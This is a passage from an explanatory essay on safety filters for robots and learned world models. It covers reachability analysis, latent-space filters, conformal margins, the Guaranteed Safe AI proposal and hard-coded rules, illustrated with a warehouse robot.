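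The cost function can also be wrong. Cameras record only pixels, so a trained classifier has to recognise people, and a penalty of 1,000 has no effect if the classifier mistakes somebody in a brown coat for a stack of boxes. LeCun's design also includes a learned estimate of future costs, which can be wrong as well. Even with the correct figure of 5%, the formula would favour a shortcut that saved a full minute. LeCun is right that such a system acts to minimise the costs it is given, but that doesn't limit what happens in the warehouse. The alternative is to rule out some actions altogether, however much time they would save.

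### Braking before the edge

*Reachability analysis* identifies in advance the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. Suppose the robot is driving straight towards the edge of the loading bay and can brake at 1 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at 2 m/s it needs 2 m. If it is 1.5 m from the edge at that speed, it hasn't failed yet, but it can no longer avoid going over.

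Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the general rule as

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s. In this case it is the distance to the edge, which is negative once the robot has gone over. The function f(s, a) gives the next state after action a. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always takes the safest action from now on. At 2 m/s, V is 1 m when the robot is 3 m from the edge, and −0.5 m when it is 1.5 m away.

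A *safety filter* uses V to check each action before the robot carries it out. The filter allows the action if it leads to a state where V is above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest action. Suppose the threshold is zero, and the robot is 2.3 m from the edge, moving towards it at 2 m/s and choosing an action every tenth of a second. If the robot keeps its speed for the next tenth of a second, it will be 2.1 m away and need 2 m to stop, so the filter allows this. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², it will be 2.095 m away and need 2.205 m, so the filter brakes instead.

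If f is exact and V is positive at the start, the robot will never go over the edge, whatever its policy proposes. Each action the filter allows leads to a state from which braking still works, and braking never makes V smaller. This guarantee holds even if the policy is a huge neural network that nobody understands, but the filter only limits what the robot can do and doesn't make its behaviour predictable.

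This certainty depends on how quickly the robot can brake. On a wet floor it might brake at only 0.5 m/s² and need 4 m to stop. A filter designed for a dry floor would still let it get within 2.1 m at full speed.

Exact reachability also needs a small model. A table with 100 values for each of three quantities has a million entries, and a table with ten quantities has 10²⁰.

### Safety filters in latent space

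Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to express as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore did the calculation in the latent state of a learned world model. They trained the model on recordings, then trained a classifier on labelled images to recognise failures. They used the classifier's output as ℓ. The latent state had far too many numbers for a table, so they used reinforcement learning inside the model's rollouts to estimate V and the safest action.

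In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recording, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The estimate of V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. The training data had 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate spills. To give the filter something to correct, they trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, it dropped a single Skittle. A good policy worked equally well with and without the filter.

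The filter still prevented spills when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. They think the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the transition model could not predict that they would move differently. They note that the method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong.

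A later system, *AnySafe* (2025), lets an operator choose the failure while the robot is in use by giving the filter an image of what to avoid. The filter treats every latent state that is similar enough to the image as a failure, so it relies even more on which states the encoder represents as similar.

A filter can underestimate the danger of situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a simulated car driving into an obstacle. The training data had no examples of a car entering the obstacle, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The paper's filter uses an ensemble of predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure, so the robot avoids unfamiliar states as well as known dangers.

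These are the shares of runs that ended in failure:

| Task | No filter | First latent filter | Filter that also avoids unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block from between two others (simulated, 50 runs) | 36% | 20% | not tested |
| Lifting an open bag of sweets (real, 15 runs) | 73% | 27% | not tested |
| Pulling the middle block from a stack (simulated, 1,000 starts) | 41% | 30% | 20% |

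On the last task, the newer filter overrode the policy more often than the earlier one (38% against 7%) and left more runs unfinished (8% against 1%). One run in five still failed. These filters reduce failures, but an operator couldn't rely on any of them alone to protect people.

### What the latent state leaves out

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that reachability analysis on an ordinary world model can't give physical guarantees, because the numbers in the model's latent state don't correspond to physical quantities such as position or speed. The paper proposes training models so that parts of the latent state correspond to these quantities.

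A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) constructed a system with two quantities and an encoder that keeps only the first. The second grows by itself and never affects the first. The warehouse robot would have the same problem if its latent state recorded its location but not the temperature of a faulty battery that heats up faster the hotter it gets. While the robot was parked, its latent state wouldn't change and every prediction about that state would be correct, so the filter would keep classifying the robot as safe until the battery caught fire.

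They proved that no check on the latent states and actions can detect such a failure, because a robot with a healthy battery would produce the same ones. The engineer has to add a thermometer or train a new encoder that keeps the information the current one discards.

The proof needs a hidden quantity that keeps growing and makes the system less safe without limit. If the quantity settles down by itself, or the harm levels off, a filter can still work with an extra margin:

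real safety margin ≥ margin according to the latent state − D

To find D, the engineer takes all the real states that share one latent state and picks one as a reference. D is the most by which the real margin in any of the others can fall below the margin in the reference state. Suppose the filter reports 30 cm of clearance, which is correct for the reference state, but the encoder can't distinguish that state from others in which a crate is up to 20 cm closer. D is then 20 cm, and the robot has at least 10 cm of clearance. A second margin covers errors in the latent model's predictions.

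Mootz and colleagues found that, for learned encoders used in balancing a pole on a cart, D indicated which encoders gave a useful bound but prediction error didn't. An engineer who picks the world model with the most accurate predictions may therefore pick one that is worse for safety.

### A statistical margin around predictions

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its new predictions. It assumes only that new cases resemble the old ones, so it can be used without knowing how the model works internally.

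Suppose an engineer records nine pushes that the model didn't see in training, and measures how far each crate stopped from its predicted position. Sorted from smallest to largest, the errors are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 cm. For a margin that covers 80% of new pushes, the engineer multiplies 0.8 by 10 (one more than the number of errors) and takes the eighth smallest error, 1.6 cm. If the model predicts that the next crate will stop at 4 m, the interval is 3.984 m to 4.016 m.

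This works because the next error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth when all ten errors are sorted by size. It exceeds the eighth smallest of the other nine only if it is the largest or second largest of the ten, which has a probability of 2/10. A very inaccurate model would have the same guarantee, but with a much wider margin.

The ten errors must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. This holds if the pushes are independent and happen under the same conditions, but not if the nine calibration pushes were on a dry floor and the tenth is on a wet one. The 80% is an average over many sets of calibration pushes, so an unlucky set can give a margin that covers less than 80% of later errors.

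A safety filter can use the same idea to set its threshold. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a classifier to score how dangerous each proposed action is. They scored 598 actions known to be hazardous and allowed the filter to miss 2% of hazards. Since 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, which rounds down to 11, they set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. The filter refuses any action with that score or higher.

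They tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block changes position each time. One filter used the latent state of the planner's world model. A second used a latent state also trained on safety labels, and a third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

| What the filter reads | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
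|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Latent state also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the first accepts 15% of those caused by the block. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had dropped it, so the filter couldn't distinguish scenes that differed only in the block's position. It met its overall target by accepting very few of the hazards caused by walls. An operator who saw only the 2% figure would badly underestimate the risk near the block.

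The separate encoder kept the block and let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter. With this encoder, 7% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 48% without a filter. However, Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters on random actions, which differ from a planner's. They leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work. The guarantee also applies to one hazard at a time, so the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of hazards the robot meets.

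### Adjusting the margin while the robot works

When conditions change, engineers can use *adaptive* conformal inference, which updates the margin after every step. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, write the update as

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t)).

The target α is the share of errors that may exceed the margin, and α(t) is the share used to set the current margin. err(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a success). With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four successes, and in the long run one error in five exceeds the margin, even if new cases don't resemble the old ones. But this is only an average, so the misses could all come together when they do the most harm.

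Cao and Bansal's filter measures the difference between the latent state the model predicted and the one inferred from the next image. It puts a margin based on this difference, up to a maximum size, around the next prediction and judges the action by the most dangerous latent state it can find within that margin.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The filter by Seo and colleagues didn't respond, because the models in its ensemble kept agreeing on the wrong prediction, and the car crashed. The new filter detected the growing error and steered the car away. In a harder task with a simulated arm, the ensemble's models disagreed so often that the arm kept stalling.

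Cao and Bansal also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, their filter prevented many misses, twice as many as the best earlier filter.

The theorem behind the method is much weaker than these results. With the settings from the tomato test, it guarantees with at least 75% probability that the prediction error will exceed the margin on at most 62% of the steps in a 100-step run. This limits errors in latent states but doesn't limit how many tomatoes miss the bin. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may be false once a filter changes what the robot does. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

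### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious use of models. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example "the chance of hitting a person is below one in a million per year". The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

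This is similar to the validator for planning rules, but on a larger scale. Finding the proof may take a powerful AI system, but a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. ARIA, a British government research agency, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model people, biology or a whole city accurately enough for the proof to apply to them. The overheating battery is a small example, since a proof based on a model without temperatures could be valid and still not rule out overheating.

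Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, and other defenders reply that the model can be cautious instead of accurate. In the loading bay, if the model allows braking deceleration to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1 m/s², one proof covers wet and dry floors. But at 0.4 m/s² the robot needs 5 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it has to drive slowly near the edge.

This is a good reply for hazards that somebody has thought of and can put a range on. It doesn't help with a hazard missing from the model, and it is hard to see what range would cover everything a person might do after reading a persuasive message. Worden argues that any model with a veto over a neural network has to predict effects on people and society as well as on objects, because much of the harm that AI can do is social. Engineers can sometimes avoid needing such a broad model. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, which runs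 on rails, so its safety case can leave out streets, fields and beaches. The proposal looks most practical for systems that are similarly confined.

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the proposal, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would estimate risks without acting on the world. As Worden describes it, it would form several theories from the evidence and give each a probability. When another AI system recommends an action, Scientist AI would estimate the consequences under each theory and could act as a guardrail.

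Suppose the robot is planning to carry a heavy crate over a wooden ramp. There is a 90% probability that the ramp is sound, with a 0.1% chance of failing, and a 10% probability that rain has weakened it, with a 30% chance of failing. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A model that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.1%. Keeping both theories protects against overconfidence as long as the true theory, or one with similar consequences, is among those considered.

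### Prediction and assurance

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes prediction, which estimates what will happen, from *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting. Engineers build assurance from analysis, tests, monitoring and argument. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but assurance also requires knowing the effects of interventions, such as how safety would change if visibility got worse or a sensor failed. Zou argues that most world models don't represent the assumptions and operating limits that a safety argument depends on.

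In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose using a structural causal model to describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model combines rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that people can read and machines can check. In examples from autonomous driving, they use it to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements.

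For the loading bay, such a model could link a roof leak to a wet floor, the wet floor to weaker brakes, and weaker brakes to a lower speed limit. At 2 m from the edge, the limit would be 2 m/s on a dry floor and about 1.4 m/s on a wet one. The simple safety filter combined all of this into a single number for the brakes. With the links written down, an engineer can see which limits to change when the roof leaks, and a monitor can slow the robot when the moisture sensor stops working. The model accounts for a leak only if somebody thinks to include it.

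### Hard rules in ordinary code

A simpler design puts the most important rules in ordinary code and lets a learned model work only within them. Turing Post's *What is a Web World Model?* describes one such design from Princeton University and the University of California. When a user acts, code first works out the new state, including who owns what and which doors are locked. A language model then writes the descriptions and dialogue. Anything it adds to the world must fit a fixed format that the code can check. In a card game built this way, the language model invents new cards and the game engine applies the rules.

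The design can also reproduce a very large world without storing it. The code turns a location's coordinates into a random seed, so the language model produces the same planet each time a user visits. The main weakness is that a mistake in the coded rules affects the whole world. In one demonstration, the language model also writes a new rule when two substances first meet, to define how they react. The code checks and stores each rule, so the world stays consistent, but nobody chose those rules in advance.

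A group at Cambridge uses a formal ontology in a similar way. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic control of large language models* (2026) describes turning the ontology's constraints into software tools. A language model reads papers on chemical synthesis and can add or change database entries only through these tools. The tools enforce the constraints as the language model works, so violations don't have to be found afterwards. An entry that satisfies every constraint can still misreport the paper.

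For the warehouse robot, a coded rule might look like this:

```
def send(command):
    if command.kind == "open":
        if lock_register[command.door] != "unlocked":
            return "refused"
    motors.run(command)
```

If this function is the only way to reach the motors, the robot will never carry out a command to open a door that the register lists as locked. This holds for every plan and every wording of an instruction, including ones nobody tested, and an engineer can confirm it by reading the function's five lines of code. No world model has to be accurate for this to work, but the register does, and it can go out of date like a planner's starting facts.

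No similar rule can guarantee that the robot won't drop a crate. Code can refuse a command to open a door, but a drop can happen without any command. Code can stop the robot from lifting more than 20 kg, driving fast with a load or opening its gripper above the floor, but a damp crate may still slip out of a closed gripper while the robot obeys every rule. To limit drops, the operator has to count them over many trips or calibrate a filter on lifts that went wrong, and either result applies only to crates and floors like those in the test.
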